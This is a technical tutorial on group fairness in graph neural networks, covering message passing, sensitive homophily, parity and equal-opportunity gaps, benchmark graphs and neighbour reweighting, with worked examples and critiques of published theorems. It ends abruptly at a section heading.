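# Balancing Sensitive Groups in Graph Neural Network Aggregation: Reweighting, Sampling and Fairness-Aware Message Passing

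## How a graph neural network aggregates, and how group fairness is measured

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data made up of items and the links between them, such as the users of a social network and their friendships. It computes a numerical description of each item partly from the items linked to it, then uses that description to predict, for example, whether a person will repay a loan or which field they work in. People tend to link to others like themselves, so a prediction based on someone's contacts can depend on gender, nationality or home region even when the model isn't given that attribute. One family of remedies changes how the model averages information from linked items, so that each group contributes a more equal share to what the model computes about a person.

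### Nodes, edges and one round of averaging

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. Each node $i$ has a list of numbers $x_i$, called its features, such as age or last month's spending. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins $i$ and $j$ and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. The degree $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. A sensitive attribute is a property such as gender, age or region on which predictions should not depend, and a sensitive group is the set of nodes that share one value of it.

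The model works in layers. In each layer it replaces a node's current list of numbers, its representation, with a weighted combination of its own and its neighbours' representations. This step goes by the name of message passing, or aggregation. In the notation of Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, lightly adapted, one layer is

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \hat N(i)} \alpha_{ij}\, h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\Big), \qquad h_i^{(0)} = x_i .$$

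Here $\hat N(i)$ is the neighbourhood of $i$, including $i$ itself, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight of node $j$ in node $i$'s new representation. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ is learned during training and shared by all nodes. The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, a classifier turns each node's representation into a probability for each label.

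The common architectures differ mainly in $\alpha_{ij}$. The simplest choice is row normalisation, $\alpha_{ij} = 1/(d_i+1)$, which is a plain average over the neighbourhood. The graph convolutional network, or GCN, of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, uses symmetric normalisation instead:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i+1}\,\sqrt{d_j+1}} .$$

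This gives less weight to neighbours that have many neighbours of their own. Averaging over neighbours can improve accuracy considerably. On Cora, a network of academic papers linked by citations, Kipf and Welling's GCN classified 81.5% of papers correctly, against 55.1% for the same model without the graph.

Aggregating over all neighbours also takes a lot of computation. With an average degree of $d$, a model of $K$ layers draws on roughly $d^K$ nodes for every prediction. One of the benchmark graphs below has an average degree of 96, so two layers already draw on about 9,000 nodes. GraphSAGE (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec) avoids this by sampling. In the version given in *FairSample* (Cong, Shi and colleagues, 2024), each node draws $k$ neighbours at random and takes the mean over them and itself, so each of these $k+1$ nodes has weight $1/(k+1)$ and all other nodes have weight zero.

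Graph attention networks (GAT) learn how much weight to give each neighbour. A small trainable function scores each neighbour from the node's representation and the neighbour's, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Any of these networks can serve as a backbone, the ordinary network to which a fairness method is added. For example, *FairGAT* (2023) builds on GAT.

### One layer by hand

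Consider an example graph with six nodes. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 belong to group A, and nodes 4, 5 and 6 belong to group B. The edges are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 4–6, and only 3–4 connects the two groups. Each node has a single feature, and we set $W=1$ and omit $\sigma$ to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Row normalisation then gives the following.

| Node | Group | Averages over | Old value | New value | Weight from A | Weight from B |
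|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 7 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | A | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 7 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7 | 6 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | B | 4, 5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | B | 4, 6 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 100% |

Node 3's value, for example, becomes (8 + 6 + 7 + 3)/4 = 6. In a balanced neighbourhood, every sensitive group has equal total weight, so the last two columns would both be 50%. None of the six nodes has a balanced neighbourhood, and four of them receive no messages from the other group.

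A second layer brings in more distant nodes, but with little weight. After the first layer, one quarter of node 3's value comes from node 4. The second layer gives node 3 a weight of 1/3 in node 1's average, so group B's share in node 1 rises from zero to 1/3 × 1/4, about 8%.

The choice of weights changes these shares even when the edges stay the same. For node 4, symmetric normalisation gives a weight of 0.25 to the node itself, 0.25 to node 3, and 0.354 to each of nodes 5 and 6, which have only one neighbour each. Group A's share of the total falls from 25% to about 21%. If node 4 instead samples two of its three neighbours, node 3 is included two times out of three. Group A's share is a third when node 3 is included and zero when it isn't, which averages 22%. With attention, the share could be almost anything. For example, a learned weight of 0.1 for node 3 would make it 10%.

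### Sensitive homophily

The tendency of edges to stay within a group has a standard measure, which Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*, write as

$$H_f = \frac{\text{number of edges with } s_u = s_v}{\text{number of edges}},$$

where $s_u$ is the sensitive attribute of node $u$. In the six-node graph it is 5/6, or 83%.

The share of links that fall within a group has to be compared with a baseline, because it depends on group sizes. If a fraction $p$ of nodes belongs to one group and the rest to the other, links made without regard to group would still fall within a group about $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ of the time. That is 50% for two equal groups and 82% for a nine-to-one split, so an observed 82% indicates strong segregation in the first case and none in the second.

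Sensitive homophily is also separate from the tendency of edges to join nodes with the same *label*, which is one way a graph can help with prediction. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) reports both for two of the graphs below. In Pokec-n, 96% of edges join users from the same region and 75% join users with the same label. In the NBA graph, 73% of edges join players of the same nationality and 40% join players with the same label.

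### Two gaps between groups

Suppose the label is 1 or 0, with 1 the positive outcome, and call the two groups A and B. The statistical parity gap compares how often they receive a positive prediction. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the shares of each group for which the model predicts 1, then

$$\Delta SP = |r_A - r_B| .$$

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among nodes whose true label is positive. If $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the shares of those nodes, in each group, for which the model predicts 1, then

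$$\Delta EO = |t_A - t_B| .$$

The first idea goes back to Dwork and colleagues in 2012, and the second to Hardt, Price and Srebro in 2016. Researchers estimate both on test nodes and usually report them in percentage points. Some call the first the demographic parity gap, ΔDP, and some compute it from predicted probabilities rather than yes-or-no predictions, which can give a different number for the same model.

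Three classifiers label the same 20 people. Groups A and B have ten members each, and six people in A and three in B are truly positive.

| Classifier | Group | True positives found | False positives | Positive predictions | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 10 | | |
| P | B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Q | A | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 10 | | |
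| Q | B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| R | A | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 10 | | |
| R | B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

Classifier P makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equal opportunity, but it fails statistical parity by 30 points. Q gives both groups positive predictions at the same rate, but to do so it predicts negative for two truly positive members of A and none of B. A group's rate of positive predictions is $t\pi + f(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of the group that is truly positive, $t$ is the rate of positive predictions among those people and $f$ is the rate among the rest. The measures can differ because ΔEO compares only $t$ between groups, while ΔSP compares the whole sum, which also depends on $\pi$, a property of the data that no classifier can change.

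R closes both gaps by producing more false positives in group B, which neither measure penalises directly. It classifies 15 of the 20 people correctly, compared with all 20 for P.

Groups can have unequal shares of positives in real datasets too. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives node counts by group and label for the German credit graph. By those counts, about 72% of one gender and 65% of the other have the positive label, so a classifier that made no errors would have a ΔSP of 7.5 points.

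A model that predicts poorly can also have zero fairness gaps. In one of Qian and colleagues' runs on the NBA graph, both gaps and the F1 score were 0.00 and accuracy was 48%, which is consistent with a classifier that labels nobody positive. The gaps therefore mean little unless accuracy is reported with them.

### The benchmark graphs

Six graphs recur throughout this literature. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, assembled three of them from real social ties. Pokec-z and Pokec-n are samples from a Slovak social network as it stood in 2012, each drawn from one province and divided by its two main regions. The NBA graph links basketball players through their relationships on Twitter. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, built the other three from tables of people that recorded no social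 ties. They added an edge between two people whenever the similarity of their features reached 80% of the maximum for German, 70% for Credit and 60% for Recidivism, which many papers call Bail.

The same-group shares in the table are calculated from Dai and Wang's edge counts for the first three graphs and reported by Zhu and colleagues for the rest. The last column is $p^2+(1-p)^2$, calculated from the published group sizes.

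| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Edge means | Sensitive attribute | Task | Same-group edges | If links ignored group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 882,765 | Online tie | Region | Working field | 95.5% | 54% |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 729,129 | Online tie | Region | Working field | 95.7% | 59% |
| NBA | 403 | 16,570 | Twitter tie | US or overseas | Salary above median | 73% | 61% |
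| German | 1,000 | 22,242 | Similar account | Gender | Good or bad credit risk | 81% | 57% |
| Credit | 30,000 | 1,436,858 | Similar spending and payment | Age, up to 25 or over | Default on payment | 97% | 84% |
| Recidivism | 18,876 | 321,308 | Similar record and demographics | Race | Bail or no bail | 52% | 50% |

Credit has the highest share of same-group edges of the six graphs, at 97%, but over 90% of its nodes are in one age group, so much of that share would arise even if edges formed independently of age. In Recidivism, edges are almost independent of race, so a method that balances neighbourhoods has much less to correct there than in the Pokec graphs.

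Homophily also depends on both the graph and the sensitive attribute. Cong and colleagues ran their experiments on Pokec twice, once with region as the sensitive attribute and once with gender. About 95% of friendship edges connect users from the same region, while only 47% in Pokec-n and 46% in Pokec-z connect users of the same gender.

Graphs with the same name can differ between papers. *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning* (2021) keeps only users with complete region and work information, then takes the largest connected part, which leaves 7,659 nodes in Pokec-z and 6,185 in Pokec-n. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 137,377 edges for Credit, about a tenth of the original count. The Pokec task also varies, and Cong and colleagues predict whether a user is a student. The similarity graphs have a separate weakness because their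 edges mostly repeat information already in the features.

### Sending messages and counting in the loss

Training adjusts the matrices $W^{(l)}$ to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions on labelled nodes get worse. The balancing methods are usually compared with the two most common fairness methods, which leave the averaging rule unchanged and alter the training objective instead. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the representations, while the classifier is trained to produce representations that make those predictions wrong. FairGNN, Dai and Wang's method, is the standard example. The other method, a fairness penalty, adds a term to the loss that grows with the difference between groups, such as the difference in their average predicted probability. The researcher chooses the weight that multiplies this term.

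A node thus contributes to its neighbours' representations through $\alpha_{ij}$, and it also contributes to the loss if it has a training label. Most nodes do only the first. In Dai and Wang's set-up for Pokec-z, every node sends messages to its neighbours, but only 500 of the 67,797 nodes (under 1%) have training labels.

Suppose that only nodes 1 and 5 in the six-node graph have labels. Nodes 2 and 3 are then absent from the prediction loss, but they supply two thirds of node 1's representation. Doubling the weight of node 5's error would give group B more influence on training, but node 1 would still average over group A alone. Changing $\alpha_{13}$ would alter the representation of node 1 that the classifier receives, without changing any labelled node's weight in the loss. With GAT, the effects of loss weights and aggregation weights are harder to separate, because the loss also trains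 the attention weights.

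## Why averaging over neighbours makes group membership easier to read

Averaging over neighbours cancels out much of the variation between individuals, which makes the sensitive groups easier to tell apart. It also usually brings the groups' average representations closer together, which has the opposite effect. When most edges connect members of the same group, the group averages barely move while most of the individual variation disappears, so a person's new representation can reveal more about their group than their own features did.

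### The gap between the group means

Cong and colleagues derived how the means change in a simplified, linear GCN with row normalisation. Because the model is linear, its $K$ layers of averaging reduce to a single weighted average of the original features, multiplied by one learned matrix $W$. The weight of node $j$ in node $i$'s average is the probability that a $K$-step random walk from $i$ ends at $j$. Each step goes to a random member of the current node's neighbourhood, possibly the node itself.

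Let $\beta_{AA}$ be the average probability that a walk starting in group A ends in group A, and $\beta_{BA}$ the average probability that a walk starting in group B ends in group A. Write $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the group means before averaging. If every node sat exactly at its group's mean, the new means would be

$$\mu_A' = \beta_{AA}\,\mu_A + (1-\beta_{AA})\,\mu_B, \qquad \mu_B' = \beta_{BA}\,\mu_A + (1-\beta_{BA})\,\mu_B ,$$

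and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mu_A' - \mu_B' = (\beta_{AA}-\beta_{BA})\,(\mu_A-\mu_B).$$

Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the factor can't exceed 1 in size and the gap can't grow. The gap keeps its full size if no edges connect the two groups, and it disappears if a walk is equally likely to end in group A wherever it starts. The factor equals $1 - c_A - c_B$, where $c_A$ is the share of group A's weight that comes from group B, and $c_B$ is the reverse. If edges form regardless of group, these shares add up to about 1 whatever the group sizes, and the gap nearly disappears.

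Real people differ from their group's mean, so the theorem adds an allowance for that. In the proof, the gap between the groups after multiplication by $W$ is at most

$$\|W\|\,\Big(|\beta_{AA}-\beta_{BA}|\;\|\mu_A-\mu_B\| + 2\sqrt{d}\,\delta\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\delta$ is the largest amount by which any feature of any node departs from its group's mean, and $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector.

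The theorem's upper bound is loose on the six-node graph from the previous section. Group A's nodes take 100%, 100% and 75% of their weight from group A, so $\beta_{AA}$ is 0.917. Group B's nodes take 25%, 0% and 0% of theirs from group A, so $\beta_{BA}$ is 0.083 and the factor is 0.833. The group means start at 7 and 1.67, a gap of 5.33, and the formula gives a gap of 4.44 after one layer. The actual gap is 4.33. But the upper bound, with $W=1$, is 7.1, larger than the gap before averaging, so the theorem doesn't prove that averaging narrows the gap on any particular graph.

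The gap can even widen. Suppose group A consists of one well-connected person with the value 3 and two others with the value 0, each linked only to the first. Their mean is 1. After averaging, the values are 1, 1.5 and 1.5, and the mean rises to 1.33 because the well-connected person's value is included in everybody's average. If group B is the mirror image, with values −3, 0 and 0, the gap grows from 2 to 2.67, although the factor $\beta_{AA}-\beta_{BA}$ is exactly 1. So the claim that the gap never grows is about expected values, and it requires the features of a group's members to be unrelated to their positions in the graph.

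### The spread within each group

A smaller gap does not by itself make predictions fairer, because the matrix $W$ is applied after the averaging, and training can make it large enough to restore the gap. With a single feature, $W$ also stretches the differences within each group by the same factor, so the gap matters only relative to the within-group spread.

The average of $m$ independent numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Take two groups of equal size, and let every neighbourhood contain $m$ nodes, counting the node itself, of which a share $h$ belongs to the node's own group. One layer then multiplies the gap by $2h-1$ and the spread by $1/\sqrt{m}$. The groups become easier to separate when

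$$|2h-1|\,\sqrt{m} > 1 .$$

Suppose the group means are +0.1 and −0.1, the values in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the classifier predicts positive for any value above 0. Before averaging, 54% of group A and 46% of group B get a positive prediction, so ΔSP is about 8 points. If each node then averages over 20 nodes, 19 of them from its own group, the means shrink to ±0.09, but the standard deviation falls to 0.22. Positive predictions go to 66% of group A and 34% of group B, and ΔSP rises to about 31 points. Someone guessing a person's group from this value alone would be right 66% of the time instead of 54%.

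With 20 nodes, the break-even point is about 61% same-group neighbours, and it falls as neighbourhoods grow. The table gives ΔSP in points for the same example, where it started at 8.0.

| Same-group share | 5 nodes averaged | 20 nodes averaged | 100 nodes averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 7.1 | 15.9 |
| 80% | 10.7 | 21.2 | 45.1 |
| 100% | 17.7 | 34.5 | 68.3 |

The condition uses the absolute value of $2h-1$, so a very low same-group share also separates the groups. If 19 of the 20 nodes came from the other group, the means would swap places and ΔSP would again be 31 points.

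Averaging over the same friendships can therefore make one attribute easier to read and another harder. In Pokec-z, users have 26 neighbours on average, and about 96% of links join users from the same region, while about 46% join users of the same gender. If the groups are treated as equal in size, one round of averaging would make regions almost five times as easy to separate, measured by the gap between groups divided by the spread within them. For gender, this ratio would fall to about a fifth of its original value.

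Several assumptions make these figures larger than they would be in a real network. Neighbours often resemble each other in ways unrelated to the sensitive attribute, and averaging doesn't cancel the traits they share. If any two nodes in a neighbourhood have a correlation of 0.1 within their groups, the spread in the 20-node example falls only to 0.38, and ΔSP rises to 19 points rather than 31.

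Overlap matters in the same way with more than one layer. If no two neighbours had further contacts in common, a second layer would leave 81% of the original gap and 7% of the original spread, and ΔSP would reach 74 points. In a closed circle of 20 friends who all know each other, the second layer would average the same 20 people again, and the spread would not shrink further. Real friendship networks fall between these two cases.

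The effect of averaging on ΔSP also depends on the classifier's threshold. If the classifier in the example required a value above 0.5, averaging would reduce ΔSP from 7.0 to 2.9 points, because almost nobody in either group would then reach the threshold. Group membership would still be easier to read from the representation, but ΔSP depends on how the classifier uses that information.

### Measurements on real graphs

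Lin and colleagues tested directly how easily group membership can be read from a network's output, using Pokec-z. They trained a two-layer GCN and a two-layer multilayer perceptron, which uses each node's features but no edges. Both had the same hidden dimensions and activation function, and neither received the sensitive attribute. They then froze the first layer of each network and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict each user's region from that layer's output.

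With the edgeless network, the logistic regression assigned every user to the larger region. It was far more accurate with the GCN for users whose neighbours mostly came from the smaller region. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two networks, because these users tend to belong to the smaller region themselves, and a classifier that always guesses the larger one does badly on them.

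Lin and colleagues concluded that the edgeless network's output had little correlation with region, but their test doesn't support that conclusion. About 64% of Pokec-z users live in the larger region, and when the signal is weak and the groups are uneven, a classifier will guess the larger group almost every time. In the worked example, with groups in that proportion, the best possible classifier would recognise 0.3% of the smaller group before averaging and 38% afterwards. Information about group membership was present before averaging, but it was rarely strong enough to change the classifier's guess. The experiment fits the account of gap and spread well, although it covers only one graph and measures what someone could infer from the representations rather than how the GCN treats people.

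Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs*, compared the predictions themselves. They trained a network that ignores edges and five graph networks on three benchmarks, five times each. The graph networks were GCN; GAT; SGC, which drops the nonlinearity between layers; APPNP, which mixes each node's starting representation back in at every step; and JKNet, which combines the outputs of several layers. The networks' ΔSP values, in points with standard deviations, were as follows.

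| Model | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | NBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.5 ± 0.9 | 22.4 ± 1.9 |
| SGC | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 2.2 ± 0.3 | 22.6 ± 3.9 |
| GCN | 3.3 ± 2.4 | 3.5 ± 0.5 | 23.7 ± 2.7 |
| APPNP | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 2.0 ± 1.3 | 26.5 ± 3.3 |
| GAT | 2.4 ± 0.6 | 3.7 ± 2.2 | 20.1 ± 16.2 |
| JKNet | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.9 ± 2.1 | 27.8 ± 8.4 |

SGC is the closest match to the derivation. Its gap was three times that of the edgeless network on Pokec-z, but only about one and a half times on Pokec-n. Most of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs. JKNet on Pokec-z and GAT on NBA had smaller average gaps than the edgeless network.

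The NBA results fit this account poorly. Given the dataset's edge counts and group sizes, and assuming that both groups have the same average degree, one round of averaging should keep about 32% of the gap between US and overseas players and cut the spread to 11%, nearly tripling the ratio of gap to spread. But GCN's ΔSP was only 1.3 points above that of the edgeless network. One likely reason is that the average player is linked to about 82 of the other 402, so different players' averages draw on many of the same people and are far from independent. Training also matters because it sets the network's weights to predict the label, and the features that separate the groups best may get little weight.

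### Amplification on random graphs

An earlier version of Jiang and colleagues' paper, which Lin and colleagues cite, used random graphs to study how the structure of a graph affects group fairness. The published version leaves out the amplification theorem, but the gap-and-spread argument gives a condition of the same kind. Take $n$ nodes in two equal groups, and connect each same-group pair with probability $p$ and each other-group pair with probability $q$. The same-group share is then about $p/(p+q)$ and the average neighbourhood has about $n(p+q)/2$ nodes. Substituting these into the inequality above shows that averaging makes the groups easier to separate when

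$$n\,(p-q)^2 > 2\,(p+q).$$

With 1,000 nodes, $p=0.03$ and $q=0.01$, a node has about 20 neighbours, 75% of them from its own group, and averaging raises the ratio of gap to spread by a factor of 2.2. Dividing both probabilities by four keeps the share at 75% but leaves only about five neighbours, which lowers the factor to 1.1. Whether averaging amplifies a difference therefore depends on the number of neighbours as well as on homophily.

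If $p = q$, the left side of the inequality is zero and the condition can't hold. Yet Lin and colleagues' theorem on amplification assumes exactly this case. They treat each node's representation as the sum of a fair part and a "bias residual" $b_i$, the part responsible for biased predictions. They then define the bias of a layer as one divided by the average squared distance between a node's residual and the mean residual of its own group, $\mu(i)$. For a linear GCN with row normalisation, the theorem states that

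$$\mathbb{E}\,\|b_i' - \mu(i)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{d_i}\Big]\;\mathbb{E}\,\|b_i-\mu(i)\|^2 ,$$

where $b_i'$ is the residual after averaging. This is the $1/m$ rule for the variance, so the spread shrinks and the bias as defined goes up. (The theorem prints the final inequality the wrong way round, as if the bias went down.)

The proof assumes a Gilbert random graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of an edge. Edges therefore don't depend on group membership, so each person's neighbours are a random sample of the whole population and both groups' averages move towards the same overall mean. Only the weight each node gives itself keeps them apart. In the example with 20 nodes, averaging would multiply the gap between the group means by 0.05 and the spread by 0.22, so the groups would become harder to separate and ΔSP would drop from 8 points to about 2. Lin and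 colleagues' measure would still show more bias, because it includes the spread but not the gap.

They argue that the group means stay the same, in which case a smaller spread would mean more separation. However, the equation they prove in the appendix is for the mean of all nodes together. Their next step applies it to each group separately, but it doesn't hold for each group on a Gilbert graph. The assumption also conflicts with the strong homophily of Pokec-z, which they set out to explain.

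The theorem applies to a different setting, where no edges cross between the groups and each group forms its own random graph. In that setting, the group means don't change in expectation and the spread shrinks as stated. The theorem is still a fair approximation when 95% of edges are within the same group. But it can't support the paper's claim that *unbalanced* neighbourhoods are the cause, because the same-group share isn't in the formula, and averaging over a balanced neighbourhood shrinks the spread just as much. That claim requires Cong and colleagues' factor for the gap.

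### Counting links within and between groups

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Equipping Federated Graph Neural Networks with Structure-Aware Group Fairness*, tie bias to the overall shares of edges within groups ($H_{intra}$) and between groups ($H_{inter}$). They study federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Under their theorem, which assumes a linear network with normally distributed features, the correlation between a node's representation and its group strengthens as $|H_{intra}-H_{inter}|$ grows and disappears when the two shares are equal.

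For two groups of equal size, $H_{intra}-H_{inter}$ equals $2h-1$, and the theorem agrees with the factor for the gap. With unequal groups, the two no longer agree. In a graph with a nine-to-one split and group-blind edges, $h$ is at its baseline of 82%, so the difference is 0.64 and the theorem implies a correlation. But a random walk on that graph would end in the larger group about 90% of the time whichever group it started in, so averaging would nearly close the gap.

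The formula behind the theorem has a related problem, because it is proportional to $N_0\mu_0 - N_1\mu_1$, where $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the group sizes, rather than to the difference in means, $\mu_0-\mu_1$. Suppose 900 people in one group and 100 in the other all have the value 1. The groups do not differ, and a row-normalised average leaves everyone at 1. But the formula contains 900 − 100 = 800, so it implies a correlation unless the two edge shares are equal.

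The proof also holds the overall spread of the representations fixed while the mix of edges varies. It therefore compares one graph with another and can't show whether averaging makes a given graph's groups easier to separate.

These flaws matter in practice because Cui and colleagues weight each party's model in the shared one partly by a balance score for that party's graph, $1-|H_{intra}-H_{inter}|$. A party whose graph has a nine-to-one group split and no segregation would score 0.36 out of 1. Comparing the within-group share with the group-blind baseline would avoid this.

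### Structural bias beyond homophily

Recidivism is a check on how much homophily can explain, because its edges are almost independent of race. Averaging over its neighbourhoods of about 35 nodes should cut the separation between groups by more than half. Yet in Lin and colleagues' experiments, a plain GCN had a ΔSP of 8.5 points on Recidivism, nearly the same as its 8.9 points on Pokec-z. Jiang and colleagues' GCN had 3.3 points on Pokec-z, so the level depends heavily on the experimental set-up. Features that differ strongly by race, or different shares of positive labels, could produce a gap like the one on Recidivism even without any effect from the edges.

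The graph can also contribute in ways that the same-group share doesn't measure. In the star-shaped groups described earlier, for example, a gap widened because the best-connected people had unusual values.

A difference in degree can also make group membership easier to read. Suppose every neighbourhood is balanced and both groups have a mean of 0, but members of group A average over 4 nodes and members of group B over 100. If the original values have a standard deviation of 1, the averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 0.1 in group B. A classifier that requires a value above 0.3 would select 27% of group A and 0.1% of group B.

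GCN's symmetric normalisation can also create a gap between groups, because the weights a node gives to its neighbourhood don't add up to one. If every node in the six-node graph starts with the value 1, row normalisation leaves all six values unchanged. Symmetric normalisation raises node 4 to 1.21 and lowers nodes 5 and 6 to 0.85, giving group means of 0.996 and 0.971. This small gap comes entirely from the pattern of degrees, since the original feature was unrelated to group membership.

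### Balanced neighbourhoods and equal opportunity

According to Cong and colleagues' formula, the expected gap closes when $\beta_{AA}=\beta_{BA}$, and balanced neighbourhoods are one way to meet this condition. Lin and colleagues prove a more general version that if every neighbourhood, counting the node itself, contains the groups in the same proportions, both groups' residuals centre on the same point. Any shared proportion works, but they use half and half because a more extreme ratio would require removing many edges. Once one layer has closed the expected gap, further row-normalised layers keep it closed because they only average values with the same expectation.

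The definition of balance has to include the node itself. Cong and colleagues count only the neighbours, but a person with ten neighbours from each group still gives 1/21 of the total weight to their own features, which preserves about 5% of the gap between the groups. The groups are nevertheless much harder to separate than before, because the spread only falls to 22% of its original size.

Equal opportunity, by contrast, concerns only people whose true label is positive. Neighbourhoods can contain equal numbers from each group and still differ in how many positive people they contain. Suppose half of each group is truly positive, and everyone averages over 20 people, ten from each group. Within group A, people link only to those who share their label. All other links ignore the label. The feature is 1 for positive people and 0 for the rest, plus a little noise that remains after averaging.

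| | Positive people among the 20 | Average feature |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, truly positive | 10 from A, 5 from B | 0.75 |
| Group A, truly negative | 0 from A, 5 from B | 0.25 |
| Group B, truly positive | 5 from A, 5 from B | 0.50 |
| Group B, truly negative | 5 from A, 5 from B | 0.50 |

Both groups have a mean of 0.5, so the group-mean gap is zero. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 predicts positive for half of each group, so ΔSP is also zero. But it correctly identifies nearly all the people in group A whose true label is positive, and only half of those in group B, where everyone is at the threshold and noise determines the predictions. ΔEO is therefore about 50 points. Balancing by group removed the difference in means but left group B's representations with no information about the label.

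Equal means don't guarantee statistical parity either. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the threshold moves to 0.6, the classifier selects half of group A and about 2% of group B, and ΔSP rises to nearly 48 points. Matching the whole distribution of representations between the groups would prevent this, since any threshold would then select the same share of each. Matching distributions still wouldn't ensure equal opportunity, because the truly positive members of one group could rank lower within their group than those of the other group do within theirs.

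## Changing the weights of neighbours

The most direct way to balance a neighbourhood is to keep all its edges and change how much each neighbour counts. In the plainest scheme, each sensitive group gets a total weight of one half, and its members share that half equally. If a neighbourhood, counting node $i$ itself, contains $a$ members of $i$'s own group and $b$ members of the other group, the weights are

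$$\alpha_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/(2a) & \text{if } s_j = s_i \\ 1/(2b) & \text{if } s_j \neq s_i . \end{cases}$$

If every node has at least one other-group neighbour, these weights close the expected gap between the group means. But they can make a node's representation depend heavily on one or two people, and they do not help a node whose neighbours all belong to its own group.

### The cost of equal group weights

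If a person's neighbourhood contains 20 people, 19 from their own group (including themselves) and one from the other, a plain average gives each a weight of 5%. Weighting the two groups equally gives the one neighbour from the other group 50% and each of the remaining 19 people 2.6%.

An average this uneven is noisier than a plain one. If people's values vary independently and by the same amount, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over

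$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2}$$

people. With equal group weights this effective number is $4ab/(a+b)$, which is 3.8 in the example. Deleting neighbours until the groups were equal would leave one person from each, or 2 in total. The table gives other mixes of 20 people.

| Own group / other group | Weight of each other-group neighbour | Effective number, equal group weights | Number left after deletion |
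|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 | 5% | 20 | 20 |
| 15 / 5 | 10% | 15 | 10 |
| 18 / 2 | 25% | 7.2 | 4 |
| 19 / 1 | 50% | 3.8 | 2 |

Reweighting never does worse than deletion on this measure, but it never keeps twice as many people either. (Lin and colleagues balance neighbourhoods by sampling, which is a random form of reweighting.)

The extra noise makes labels harder to predict. Suppose everyone in the neighbourhood has the same label, and a feature averages +0.3 for one label and −0.3 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that checks the sign of a plain average over 20 people would be right 91% of the time. Equal group weights on a 19-to-1 neighbourhood would reduce this to 72%, and deletion would reduce it to 66%. Using only the person's own feature would give 62%, so both methods would lose most of the benefit of the graph.

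In the 19-to-1 neighbourhood, the lone neighbour accounts for 95% of the variance of the weighted average. If that neighbour is unusual, or is recorded in the wrong group, the other 19 can't do much to correct the average. And if the same neighbour is the only other-group contact of 50 people, they supply half of each person's new representation.

A compromise is to raise the other group's share but keep it below one half. Giving the lone neighbour 25% of the weight would leave half of the original gap between the group means, with an effective number of neighbours of 10.9. In the earlier example with group means of +0.1 and −0.1, ΔSP would be 13 points, compared with 31 under plain averaging and zero with equal group weights.

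### Nodes with nothing to reweight

In the six-node graph, only nodes 3 and 4 have a neighbour from the other group. Compared with plain averaging, equal group weights change node 3's new value from 6 to 5 and node 4's from 3 to 4.33, and leave the other four nodes' values the same. The gap between the group means is 5.33 at the start, 4.33 after plain averaging and 3.56 with equal group weights.

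Like those four nodes, most users in the Pokec graphs have no neighbour from the other region. *FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 42,783 such users out of 67,797 in Pokec-z (63%) and 46,134 out of 66,569 in Pokec-n (69%). The remaining users have, on average, only about 2.4 neighbours from the other region. In Recidivism, by contrast, just 32 of 18,876 people have no neighbour of another race.

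These counts limit what any reweighting can achieve in one layer. Let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the shares of the two groups that have at least one other-group neighbour, and suppose that each of those nodes gives the other group a total weight of $w$. The expected gap is then multiplied by

$$1 - w\,(R_0 + R_1).$$

With $w=1/2$ and both shares at 37%, as in Pokec-z overall, 63% of the gap would remain. This improves on plain averaging, which would leave about 91%, but is still far from balance. A second layer would help, because some of a user's same-region friends have friends in the other region.

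### Random walks that choose a group first

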